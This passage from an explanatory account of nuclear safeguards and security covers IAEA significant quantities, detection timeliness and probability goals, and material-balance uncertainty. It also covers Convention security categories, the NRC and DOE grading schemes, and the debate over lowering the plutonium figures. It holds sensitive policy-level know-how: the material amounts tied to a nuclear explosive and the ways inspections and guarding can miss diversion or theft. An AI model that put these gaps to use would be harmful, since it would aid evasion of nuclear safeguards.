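| Uranium-233 | Direct-use | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| HEU (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | Direct-use | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
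| Uranium below 20 percent, including natural and depleted | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes of thorium |

Direct-use material could go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment or irradiation, while indirect-use material would first need one or the other. Each significant quantity is meant to be the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded".

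People often shorten this to the amount, or the minimum amount, needed to build a bomb. Moore objects to both versions. The UN experts wanted to know how much material a typical warhead would require, but the glossary's definition refers to the amount below which an inspector can rule out a device, which should be smaller. The IAEA adopted the stricter definition but kept the figures from the looser one, and critics have since called for smaller values.

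The figures also changed meaning between the UN report and the glossary. In A/6858, the 25 kilograms referred to the total weight of uranium enriched to 90 to 95 percent. In the glossary, it refers only to the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. The difference is small at 93 percent enrichment, where about 27 kilograms of uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but at 20 percent it takes 125 kilograms of uranium to contain the same amount. The UN figure for plutonium applied to one nearly pure isotope, while the glossary's applies to almost any mixture of isotopes. The IAEA acknowledges that its values match the threshold amounts in weight "though not exactly in composition".

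The tonnages at the bottom of the table probably have a different origin. Ten tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium are the same amounts that a state may exempt from safeguards under the model agreement. Ten tonnes of natural uranium also contains about 70 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the 75 kilograms in the table. A state may therefore hold a whole significant quantity of natural uranium without safeguards, but only an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium.

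The IAEA's detection goals comprise the significant quantities and the associated times and probabilities. The agency acknowledged that these goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and that whoever selects them must also consider policy.

### The American cable of October 1977

*US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), a declassified memorandum, shows how the United States arrived at its position on these numbers. Shea and Smith, both senior officials, sent it to the NRC's commissioners in February 1978 as SECY-78-93. In an attached cable of 23 October 1977, the State Department told American diplomats what to seek.

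The cable proposed 8 kilograms of plutonium, 8 of uranium-233, 25 of uranium-235 in more highly enriched uranium, 75 of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, and 20 tonnes of thorium. These are the values in the glossary. The cable added that 100 kilograms "would also be acceptable" for the less enriched uranium, which suggests that the 75-kilogram figure was not firmly held. It also capped the total weight of the less enriched uranium at 20 tonnes, because that was how much depleted uranium a state could exempt.

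The cable differed from the final table on enrichment. The government preferred to divide the two classes of uranium at 10 percent. It would accept 20 percent, though it understood that the IAEA had practical problems making distinctions at that level, and it opposed a separate class for uranium in between. The cable gives no reason for preferring 10 percent, but the figure matches the advice Los Alamos gave in 1954.

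The NRC's staff recommended 20 percent "in the absence of any additional information", arguing that it would be consistent with American domestic rules. This was reasonable administratively but added nothing to the technical case, because the domestic rules had adopted the 20 percent line without the quantity limit that originally went with it.

According to Shea and Smith, the criteria came mainly from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They write that "no formal study or analyses" had produced the criteria and that nobody had rigorously checked them for consistency. Officials meant to send the cable in time for a SAGSI meeting on 28 September but missed the date. On 7 October the NRC's staff suggested writing a report to support the criteria. The other departments apparently thought there was no time, because they wanted a position on record before talks in Europe later that month.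 The cable went out two days before the talks, without the NRC's clearance.

All of this describes only the American proposal. SAGSI's own work had gone on for several years and involved experts from other governments. The cable came too late for the September meeting, so it cannot have shaped what SAGSI decided there, but the officials behind it had been advising Bennett during the year and may have influenced the group through him. The values could equally be identical because everyone was drawing on the same UN report. SAGSI may have had better analysis behind its figures than the State Department did, but the only analysis the IAEA's booklet mentions for the quantities is A/6858.

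The NRC's staff also thought the two uranium values were inconsistent. They argued that a bomb builder could directly use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium but could not directly use less enriched uranium in any quantity. Yet the value for less enriched uranium was only three times as large, so they thought either it was too low or the value for highly enriched uranium was too high.

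Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, however, later did a calculation by which the 75-kilogram value for less enriched uranium is too high. At 20 percent enrichment, 375 kilograms of uranium contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If a state enriched that uranium further, it would have about three significant quantities of HEU.

Both objections have merit, because the class runs from depleted uranium to uranium enriched to 19.9 percent. A single value covers material that still needs almost all the work of enrichment and material that needs very little more. The result is odd at the 20 percent line, where a significant quantity drops from about 377 kilograms of uranium at 19.9 percent to 125 kilograms at 20 percent. The sliding scale that the agency already used for exemptions would have avoided this jump, but it would have required a separate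 calculation for every batch.

### How soon inspectors must notice

Inspectors also need to know how quickly they must detect that material is missing. SAGSI started from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of an explosive device. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the state has already built and tested all the other parts.

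SAGSI advised that the detection time, the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its discovery, should be of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time. The IAEA took this to mean between one and three times as long. The 2001 glossary, which Cochran quotes, contains a round-number goal for each kind of material:

| Material | SAGSI's conversion time | Timeliness goal, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
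| Plutonium or HEU that has not been in a reactor | 7 to 10 days, as metal | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | About one year | One year |

In 1983 the IAEA aimed to detect diverted plutonium or HEU within two to three weeks, but it later loosened the goal to a month. Cochran finds this puzzling, because a state might convert the material into a weapon in ten days. The rule that detection may take one to three times the conversion time just allows 30 days, but it guarantees only that inspectors would notice at about the time a device could be ready or a few weeks later. Cochran's larger complaint is that even detection within ten days would leave diplomats no time to act, since the IAEA's staff must report to the Board and the Board to the Security Council. A safeguards goal can hardly solve that problem,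 because no inspection schedule can make the conversion time longer.

The agency can relax the goals for a country once it has concluded that the country has no undeclared nuclear material. It also sometimes misses them. According to Cochran, tight budgets and resistance from member countries keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

Timeliness goals mainly guard against abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once and tries to use it quickly. The IAEA thought this less likely than a slow diversion over years, because a state in a hurry could withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, explains that inspectors test for each kind of diversion separately. The quantity part of the goal covers a whole accounting period, usually a year, and the timeliness part covers shorter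 intervals within it. When the IAEA judges its own performance, it gives the quantity part more weight.

A complete stocktaking every few weeks would be impossible at many plants. Staff have to stop the process, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert everything into a form they can measure accurately, which often takes more than ten days. If the IAEA required this every seven to ten days, the plant would never produce anything. Four shutdowns a year was the practical maximum in 1983, and most operators wanted only one or two. Between shutdowns, inspectors relied on seals, cameras and partial inventories, and at some larger plants they were present all the time.

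### How sure they must be

No inspection system catches everything, so the IAEA also set a target probability of detection. In 1983 it aimed for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of the goal quantity, and a less than 5 percent chance of a false alarm, in which an innocent discrepancy is treated as a possible diversion.

Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms, so a state that took one would have to empty four cans. Inspectors opening cans at random would need to open 44 to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the four, and 52 to have a 95 percent chance. The significant quantity thus determines how many cans the inspectors have to open. If it were 4 kilograms, only two cans would be empty, and the inspectors would have to open 69 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one.

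The same applies to the timetable. Moore estimates that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections, and says the cost makes any change politically charged.

In 1982 the IAEA inspected about 500 facilities. If inspectors ran one test a year at each of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, they would expect about 25 false alarms even if every government was honest. The IAEA therefore uses the 5 percent only to decide how many samples to take. When a sample looks wrong, inspectors investigate before anyone accuses a government, and most anomalies turn out to be printing mistakes, faulty instruments or measurement errors.

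### When the uncertainty exceeds the quantity

Counting works well when the material comes in separate items. At a typical research reactor, inspectors try to detect whether a single fuel assembly is missing. An assembly normally contains no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, a small fraction of the significant quantity. At a power reactor, one used assembly contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. In both cases the IAEA can detect losses considerably smaller than the one significant quantity its standard requires.

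Plants that handle powders, liquids and gases are harder. Staff there cannot count the material, so they measure it and draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. It should have 400 kilograms left. The staff shut down the plant, clean out the equipment and find 370, so 30 kilograms is unaccounted for. That is nearly four significant quantities, but it may be only measurement error, because every figure in the balance is measured imperfectly.

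In 1983 the IAEA put the usual uncertainty in measuring nuclear material at about 1 percent. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The plant's records would look much the same whether all the plutonium was there or 8 kilograms (one significant quantity) were missing.

If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, the balance at a plant with no missing material would come out within 80 kilograms of zero in about two years out of three. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, inspectors would have to disregard any shortfall under about 130 kilograms. A real loss of 8 kilograms would then trigger an alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing is missing. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. For inspectors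 to detect the loss of a single significant quantity with the same probability, the plant would have to cut its uncertainty from 80 kilograms to about 2.4, or 0.03 percent of what it handles.

Eight tonnes a year is a realistic amount for the largest reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Cochran puts the typical discrepancy at such plants at 0.5 to 1 percent, or 40 to 80 kilograms for eight tonnes. In 1983 this was still mostly a future problem. None of the large plants that handled plutonium or HEU in bulk was yet under safeguards, and most were in countries with nuclear weapons. At all but one of the smaller plants under safeguards, the IAEA could detect the loss of one significant quantity through accounting, "although sometimes with difficulty".

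American officials had argued in 1977 about what to do when a goal was out of reach. The cable argued that the IAEA should not lower its goals to suit its present abilities, because the shortfall showed where it needed more money and research. The NRC's staff replied that a goal should be achievable by some foreseeable means within a reasonable time. They doubted that any country with a plant reprocessing 100 tonnes of fuel a year could meet the plutonium goal. The arithmetic supports them, since used fuel is about 1 percent plutonium and 100 tonnes therefore contains about a tonne. A 1 percent uncertainty in that amount is 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. An American action plan in the NRC's files also conceded that IAEA safeguards did not always provide the desired sensitivity, certainty or timeliness.

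The IAEA's solution was to keep the detection goal at one significant quantity everywhere and set a separate inspection goal for each plant. The inspection goal depended on how accurately the operator could measure, how much material passed through and what form it was in. At a few plants making low-enriched fuel, it was as high as five significant quantities, or 375 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA defended this by arguing that a state would still have to enrich the uranium or put it in a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to notice.

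This is a sensible way to run inspections, since demanding an impossible accuracy would have led to either constant alarms or a pretence of success, but it makes the published table easy to misread. Someone who sees 8 kilograms of plutonium in a glossary may think inspectors can detect the loss of that much at any plant, when it is only the amount they aim to detect. The NRC's staff also worried that governments would treat any loss below the goal quantity as tolerable.

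Cameras, seals and resident inspectors make up for some of what accounting misses, but in 1983 the IAEA had no satisfactory way to calculate how much. Its target of a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion applied only to the accounting. Nearly all plants used both accounting and surveillance, and nobody could calculate the overall chance of detection for them.

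## Security categories by type and quantity of material, since 1972

Accounting can reveal a theft only after it has happened, so governments also need fences, locks and guards to prevent one, and they have to decide how heavily to guard each stock. Most governments start from the three-category table in the international convention and the IAEA's recommendations. Category I, the most heavily guarded, starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, a quarter of the significant quantity that IAEA inspectors use.

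### Why theft needs its own scale

In *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the 1989 revision of its recommendations, the IAEA was concerned that "a technically competent group" could make a nuclear explosive from stolen plutonium, uranium-233 or highly enriched uranium. Thieves are a small group without the plants and national laboratories that a state can use when it diverts its own material.

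On guards and fences the IAEA can only advise, and the 1989 text says that its recommendations "are not mandatory upon a State".

For highly enriched uranium, Category I starts at 5 kilograms of uranium-235, a fifth of the significant quantity. The treaty that sets this threshold does not explain it. One plausible reason for setting it so low is that thieves could combine material stolen from several separately guarded sites. Another is that guards have to be in place before anything is stolen, so waiting until a site held a full significant quantity would make little sense.

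### The table

A panel of experts wrote the IAEA's first recommendations on physical protection in 1972. A revised version came out in 1975 as INFCIRC/225, and the agency issued further revisions in 1977, 1989, 1993, the late 1990s and 2011. Governments also put the table into a treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which they adopted in October 1979 and opened for signature in March 1980. The Centre for International Law in Singapore publishes the text as *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*. For material that has not been in a reactor, its table comes to this:

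| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Between 500 g and 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium at 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Between 1 and 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium from 10 to just under 20 percent | None | 10 kg or more | Between 1 and 10 kg |
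| Uranium-235 in enriched uranium below 10 percent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Smaller amounts, and natural uranium, need only "prudent management practice". The main figures have stayed the same. In 1978, American export rules started Category I at 2 and 5 kilograms, and the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, which copies the table from the 2011 revision, has the same values.

The uranium rows list the mass of uranium-235 alone, so 10 kilograms at 15 percent enrichment means about 67 kilograms of uranium in total. Unlike the significant quantities, the table has a boundary at 10 percent enrichment. American officials preferred that line for safeguards in 1977. The 20 percent boundary matters more, because no amount of uranium below it reaches Category I.

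The category therefore changes sharply at 20 percent enrichment. Hafstad's 1954 memorandum would have let a whole country hold about 6 kilograms of uranium-235 at 20 percent enrichment. That amount falls in Category I if it is in 30 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent, but in Category III, two tiers lower, if it is in slightly more uranium at 19.9 percent. A tonne of uranium at 19.9 percent contains 199 kilograms of uranium-235 but is still only in Category II, and some specialists now want large stocks of such uranium moved to Category I.

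### What each category requires

The Convention sets protection requirements for material stored during an international shipment. For Category III, the state must control access to the storage area. For Category II, guards or electronic devices must watch the area constantly, and a physical barrier with few entry points must surround it. Category I requires the same protection as Category II, but only people whose trustworthiness the state has checked may enter, and the guards must be in close communication with forces that can respond to an attack.

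Shippers of Category II and III material must agree in advance on when, where and how responsibility for it will be handed over. Category I shipments also need escorts who keep the material under constant watch. Even natural uranium shipments require advance notice if they exceed 500 kilograms.

The IAEA's recommendations are stricter than the treaty in places. Under the 1989 text, states should keep Category I material in an inner area within a larger protected one, and check the trustworthiness of everyone who regularly has access to nuclear material or facilities, whatever the category. These checks address a weakness in the treaty's scheme, because fences do little to stop employees who are allowed inside. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), from NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, reports that insiders were involved in nearly every documented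 nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known.

The table also covers only part of the danger. Saboteurs could release radioactivity from a reactor without removing any fuel, so under the 1989 text, states should protect reactors regardless of the category of material inside. The text also allows a state to choose a category for plutonium without regard to the table's quantities if the state finds a credible threat that someone might scatter it on purpose.

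### The discount for radiation

Fuel that has been in a reactor gives off intense radiation, which makes it dangerous to steal. The Convention allows states to lower such fuel by one category, from I to II or from II to III, while its radiation exceeds 100 rads an hour at one metre, unshielded. Highly enriched uranium fuel that started in Category I can therefore move to Category II after use in a reactor. As its radiation fades, the fuel can return to Category I years later.

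Specialists call this effect self-protection. It is weaker than the name suggests, since a person standing a metre from fuel at exactly the threshold would take several hours to receive a dose likely to kill. Such radiation might deter someone who wanted to stay healthy but not someone prepared to die. The IAEA's (2024) proposal for the current revision of INFCIRC/225 lists changes in the terrorist threat and concerns about self-protection among the reasons for the 2011 version.

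The most common type of used fuel, from power stations, shows how much judgement the discount involves. This fuel is in Category III at most when fresh. The Convention puts it in Category II after use, presumably because it then contains plutonium, although a state may choose another category after considering the circumstances. The 1989 recommendations, in force at the same time, instead classify used fuel by what it was when fresh, which would leave it in Category III.

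### How advice became law

Exporters can turn a recommendation into an obligation by refusing to sell to buyers who don't follow it. The US Congress did this in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978, which made adequate physical security a condition of nuclear exports. *Physical Security Assurances for U.S. Nuclear Exports* (Shea, 1978), a paper for the NRC's commissioners, includes the draft cable explaining the new policy to American embassies. Buyers would have to promise in writing that their protection was at least comparable to what INFCIRC/225 recommended. For Category I, the NRC would also review the country's programme, drawing on visits by American teams. For the lower categories, it would rely on the promise and whatever information it had.

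According to the cable, the United States could so far make the same promise only for Category I. The NRC did not yet require its licensees to follow INFCIRC/225 for Categories II and III, and did not expect to until early 1979. If a licensee refused to comply voluntarily, American officials would tell the exporting country, which could cancel the sale.

The commissioners also wanted a promise covering Category I material that the United States had shipped before the new law. The State Department objected that the law did not require this and that buyers disliked unilateral American changes to the terms. The NRC's staff suggested asking for oral confirmation instead. A written promise would have had more weight, but the department feared that insisting on one could endanger the promises about future exports.

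The Convention is binding on its members and came into force in February 1987. Its protection levels originally applied only to civilian material in international transport, so a country could keep 100 kilograms of plutonium in an unguarded warehouse without breaching them, provided it never sent the plutonium abroad. Members also had to make nuclear theft a crime and help each other recover stolen material, and these duties covered domestic material too.

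In 2005 the members agreed on an amendment that extended the treaty to domestic use, storage and transport, and to sabotage. It entered into force in May 2016. Energy Jobline (2025) reports that 138 of the Convention's 165 parties have joined the amendment, which leaves 27 bound only by the original text. The amendment requires members to follow general principles, including graded protection, but leaves much of the detail to national regulators. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) explains that regulators use INFCIRC/225 to put the principles into practice, though many say they follow its spirit rather than its exact words. Some countries have written INFCIRC/225 into bilateral agreements, which makes it binding between them.

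These security categories do not cover most of the world's weapons-usable material. *Improving the security of all nuclear materials* (2016), a joint report by the research institutes IISS, CNS and VCDNP, estimates that only 17 percent of this material is in civilian programmes. Military programmes hold nearly all the rest, much of it outside warheads, as naval fuel or in storage. The Convention's preamble records only an understanding that military material receives stringent protection. The IAEA's catalogue page for *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* describes the 1977 recommendations as covering material "whether peaceful or military", but the 2011 version is intended for civilian material, though states may use it for other purposes.

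### Adding different materials together

The Convention's table rates each material on a separate row and has no rule for a site that holds several. American regulations solve this with a formula. The NRC puts a site in Category I if it has a "formula quantity", which means a total of at least 5,000 grams calculated as follows:

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

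Uranium-235 counts only in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. The factor of 2.5 comes from the table, where Category I starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235.

Suppose a laboratory has 2,400 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 300 grams of uranium-233 and 800 grams of plutonium. Read row by row, the table puts the first in Category II, the second in Category III and the third in Category II. The formula gives:

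2,400 + 2.5 × (300 + 800) = 5,150

The laboratory therefore needs Category I security, although none of its materials would require it alone. If the laboratory shipped out 100 grams of the plutonium, the total would drop to 4,900 and the laboratory would need only Category II security.

For the boundary between Categories II and III, the NRC uses a similar sum with a limit of 1,000 grams and a factor of 2 for plutonium, because that boundary is at 500 grams for plutonium and 1,000 for uranium-235. Plutonium counts for 2.5 times as much as uranium-235 at the boundary between Categories I and II, and a little over three times as much in the IAEA's significant quantities. The properties of the materials are the same under each rule, so the ratios must reflect a preference for round numbers as well as physics.

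### Grading the form of the material

The 1989 recommendations say that a material's category should depend on its type, isotopes, physical and chemical form, dilution, radiation level and quantity, but their table omits form and dilution. Two kilograms of plutonium is therefore in Category I whether it is metal in one can or is spread through 100 drums of waste at 20 grams per drum. If each drum weighed 100 kilograms, thieves would have to move 10 tonnes to get all the plutonium and would then have to extract it.

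The US Department of Energy, which guards the government's own weapons plants and laboratories, uses a scale that takes this into account. It sorts material into five attractiveness levels according to how useful it would be to a thief. Level A is for complete weapons, which are in Category I in any quantity. Level B is mainly pure metal, level C includes oxides and concentrated solutions, level D includes weaker solutions and low-grade residues, and level E is everything else. The department then sets separate quantity limits for each level and adds a fourth category below the usual three. For 4 kilograms of plutonium, the two systems compare like this:

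| Form of the plutonium | Department of Energy level | Department of Energy category | Category in the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure metal | B | I | I |
| Oxide | C | II | I |
| Solution, 10 g per litre | D | III | I |
| Solution, less than 1 g per litre | E | IV | I |

For highly enriched uranium, Category I starts at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in metal but 20 kilograms in oxide. No quantity of material at level D or E qualifies as Category I.

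The department's scale is finer than the Convention's in most respects but coarser for uranium enriched below 20 percent. It puts all such uranium at level E, whatever its form or quantity, so even a tonne at 19.9 percent falls in the lowest category. The scale was designed to reflect a thief's difficulties more accurately than the older systems did, but it keeps their least accurate feature, the jump at 20 percent.

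The case for grading material by its form depends on how much chemical processing would delay a thief. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the delay would be too short for mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium that some reactors use. Ordinary chemistry can separate the two elements, so the group considers the fuel as great a concern as plutonium itself. The argument is weaker for drums of waste, because their bulk would hinder a theft. A regulator could reasonably relax security requirements a lot for waste and little or not at all for fresh mixed-oxide fuel, but it would have to judge each form separately.

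### Stocks just below a line

Setting categories by mass also gives plants a reason to keep their stocks just below a threshold. Category I guards are expensive, and a site with 1.9 kilograms of plutonium avoids that expense while holding nearly as much as a site with 2 kilograms. This incentive is partly useful, because a plant that sends away unneeded material to save money on guards leaves less to steal. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had removed all its material in the two highest categories by 2012.

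The incentive does harm when a site divides its stock without reducing it. The IAEA's 1989 text lets a state protect parts of a facility at different levels if they contain different categories of material. Five buildings with 1.9 kilograms each could all count as Category II, although together they hold 9.5 kilograms. The Department of Energy requires its sites to consider whether thieves could collect a Category I quantity from several such places, a problem it calls roll-up. This requirement solves much of the problem, but sites must then judge how much thieves could collect in one raid instead of simply weighing the material.

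One argument for simple tiers is that they are much easier to enforce. Anyone who knows the mass, element and enrichment can look up the category, so an inspector, a guard commander, a shipper and a foreign government will all reach the same answer. Attractiveness, by contrast, can change several times in one building as staff turn a solution into an oxide and then a metal. A plant that sets security by attractiveness must either adjust it at each step or guard everything at the level required for the most attractive form.

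The two systems also have different users. The Department of Energy owns its sites, employs specialists who can assess the material, and can change its scale without asking another government. The Convention has to work for 165 parties, some with almost no nuclear industry. A crude table that they all apply seems better than a precise one that each interprets differently, as long as the crude table errs toward too much protection. The Convention's table does so for plutonium in waste, but not for large stocks of uranium enriched to just below 20 percent.

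### Attempts to change the categories

The NRC tried to combine the two approaches. In January 2015 it published a draft technical basis for a rule on the security of special nuclear material, the American legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The rule would have let plants guard heavily diluted material less strictly than the same mass in concentrated form. It would also have added to the general regulations the extra security measures that the NRC ordered after the attacks of September 2001. The NRC later dropped the project without issuing a rule. Commercial plants still classify their material by fissile mass and enrichment, and an operator with very dilute material has to request an exemption to use lighter security.

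American policy has since moved towards lighter regulation generally. In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to revise its security rules for reactors to reduce burdens and respond to credible risks. The NRC's June 2026 proposal for fuel plants fits the same pattern. Neither aim settles how to grade material. Someone could cite credible risk to support less security for plutonium in waste, or more for a tonne of uranium enriched to 19.9 percent.

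The IAEA's members agreed in 2024 to revise INFCIRC/225 for the first time since 2011, along with three related documents. A committee of member states approved the plans at the end of that year. According to a report carried by WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport, the documents were still being drafted in 2025, with a technical meeting due that October. In February 2026, NTI described the revision as under way.

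The new version is planned as a modest revision that, according to Lackner, covers unclear definitions, computer security, insiders, new technologies such as drones and artificial intelligence, the overlap between safety and security, the security side of material accounting, and resilience in unplanned situations. Computer security is an obvious gap in the 2011 text, which mentions cyber attack only twice. NTI would like more on insiders, including a recommendation that states set up formal programmes against insider threats. NTI also notes that the 2011 text has no explicit guidance on reducing or eliminating stocks of highly enriched uranium, although more than 20 countries have pledged not to use the material in new civilian facilities.

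Lackner argues for making few changes. All member states have to agree on them, and some agreements between countries refer to a particular revision, so a new version does not automatically replace the old one. Countries would take longer to adopt more ambitious changes, perhaps so long that the next revision would come out first.

The category table is not on the list of planned changes. In 1989, the IAEA recorded a request from several governments to review the table as soon as possible, and in any case before a conference planned for 1992. The 2011 version kept the Category I thresholds at 2 kilograms for plutonium and 5 kilograms for uranium-235.

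## The dispute over whether significant quantities are too large, since the 1990s

The IAEA's significant quantities have lasted as long as the category table, even though the agency acknowledged in 1994 that they were too high. German authorities had recently broken up several attempts to sell nuclear material apparently smuggled out of Russia, and one deal would reportedly have eventually involved 4 kilograms of plutonium. That is half a significant quantity, so an official who thought a bomb required a full one could have concluded that the buyers would not have had enough.

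Cochran and Christopher Paine, a colleague at the Natural Resources Defense Council, thought such a conclusion would be dangerously wrong. In August 1994 they wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, and Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, proposing to cut the values for direct-use material about eightfold. The significant quantity would fall from 8 kilograms to 1 for plutonium and uranium-233, and from 25 kilograms to about 3 for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They published a longer report in April 1995. Cochran repeated the proposal in 2005, calling the existing values "not technically valid or defensible".

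### The case for an eightfold cut

Cochran and Paine thought the existing values suited a first, crude device. The weapons laboratories had learned decades earlier to use much less material, and some of that knowledge had spread. Cochran and Paine also thought the values were too high even for beginners, because a design like those of the mid-1940s could work with well under 8 kilograms of plutonium if its makers accepted a weaker explosion. The IAEA's definition refers to "a nuclear explosive device" and sets no minimum yield, so read literally, it includes weak ones.

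Critics also worried about how the significant quantity was used outside inspections. Officials and journalists used it to convert kilograms into bombs, for instance when they estimated North Korea's possible arsenal or discussed plutonium unaccounted for at a Japanese plant. A country with 24 kilograms of plutonium has enough for three bombs at 8 kilograms each, or six at 4 kilograms each. The IAEA had never meant the significant quantity for this purpose, but it was the only official figure most people knew.

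Other weapons specialists mostly welcomed the debate without endorsing the new values. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, expected the right answer to lie between the old and new values, and thought the value for plutonium should be 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, the former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed the change. He agreed that expert designers could use less material but doubted that terrorists could, and thought it would be a mistake to announce a lower standard. His argument is stronger for theft than for safeguards against diversion by governments, which can train or hire experts.

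The IAEA hardly disputed the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, said that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high, but that its member states set them. The US Department of Energy had recently lowered its planning figure for plutonium to 4 kilograms. Moore reports that the department still uses that figure, and attributes the difference from the IAEA's value to different assumptions about the adversary.

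### What the IAEA's figure is for

A significant quantity can be larger than the amount a bomb needs and still be a reasonable goal for inspectors. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department replied to Cochran and Paine that the agency had repeatedly reviewed the values, considering the material's mass and isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had each time found too little reason to change them.

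The allowance for material lost in processing explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If a finished device needed 4 kilograms, a state would have to lose half its plutonium in processing for 8 kilograms to be the right figure. If the device needed 1 kilogram, the state would have to lose seven-eighths.

In a 1983 booklet, the IAEA acknowledged that nuclear-weapon states can significantly reduce the amount of material needed with "highly sophisticated techniques", but treated these as "special cases that need not be considered here". There was some logic to this, because a government under safeguards would be building its first device, perhaps without a chance to test it, and would have good reason to use more material than an experienced laboratory.

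The IAEA's best argument is that the significant quantity is a planning figure, which does not permit a state to lose anything smaller. Inspectors who plan to detect 8 kilograms also have some chance of detecting 4, or 2. In the earlier example of a store with 100 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors who open 44 at random have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty can if a state has taken 8 kilograms. If it has taken only 4 kilograms, and so emptied two cans, their chance is:

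1 − (56/100 × 55/99) = 0.69

The chance of discovering the diversion of a single can is 44 percent. Even a small diversion would therefore carry a substantial risk of discovery, which should deter a government from attempting it.

The IAEA could therefore halve the significant quantity on paper without changing its inspections in practice. The same inspection of the same store can have a 90 percent chance of detecting 8 kilograms and a 69 percent chance of detecting 4 kilograms. The agency made a similar point in its reply. How well a country's neighbours are protected depends on the significant quantity, the target probability and the timetable together, so a lower significant quantity improves security only if inspectors keep the other two the same, which takes more inspectors.

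The argument is weaker for plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid, where measurement errors can hide far more than a can's worth. Even a plant that measures accurately enough to meet the present goal would detect smaller losses much less reliably. Suppose inspectors there have a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. They would then investigate any shortfall above 4 kilograms, and a real loss of 4 kilograms would trigger an investigation only half the time.

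Inspectors could instead investigate apparent losses of 2 kilograms or more. Their chance of catching the 4-kilogram loss would rise to about 79 percent without any new instruments, but about one in five stocktakings would raise a false alarm when nothing was missing. Investigating so many false alarms would take staff time, and if inspectors came to regard them as routine, they might detect less than before. Keeping a 95 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for a loss of 1 kilogram would require measurements eight times as accurate.

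The IAEA also thought there was a limit to how far it should pursue small amounts. In principle, a state could collect less than a significant quantity from each of many plants. The 1983 booklet describes this as unattractive to a government because the staff of so many installations would have to cooperate. Inspections close enough to rule it out would resemble a national security system, which the agency did not expect member states to accept.

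### Whose skill?

About 800 grams of highly enriched uranium can go critical in water regardless of who handles it, and several of the people who caused such accidents did not know this was possible. A nuclear explosive has to be made deliberately, and the amount of material it takes depends on the makers' knowledge as well as on the properties of the metal.

A safety limit based on a critical mass that physicists measured correctly in 1957 is therefore as good now as it was then, but a significant quantity can become outdated because it also depends on an assumption about the skill of the people who might try to build a device. As knowledge spreads, a beginner can do what only a leading laboratory could do before, and the amount for which a device "cannot be excluded" falls. Governments can also buy experience. Cochran wrote the 2005 paper partly in response to the exposure of the network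 run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold nuclear technology to several countries.

It is hard to decide how much skill to assume. The IAEA's values are based on a maker with little expertise, which was more plausible in 1967 than it is now. Cochran and Paine's 1 kilogram was based on a skilled designer. A value that low would probably need little revision over time, since it already allows for most of what a newcomer might learn, but the IAEA would have to inspect every country as if its engineers were among the best in the world. The Department of Energy's 4 kilograms lies between the IAEA's value and Cochran and Paine's.

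The IAEA's own definition supports the critics, because it fits a value of 4 kilograms or less better than it fits 8. Whether the possibility of a device can be excluded depends on the most capable people a government might plausibly employ, and by 1994 the agency could no longer be confident that these would be novices. Whether inspectors should plan around the lower value, however, depends largely on money.

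### What a lower value would cost

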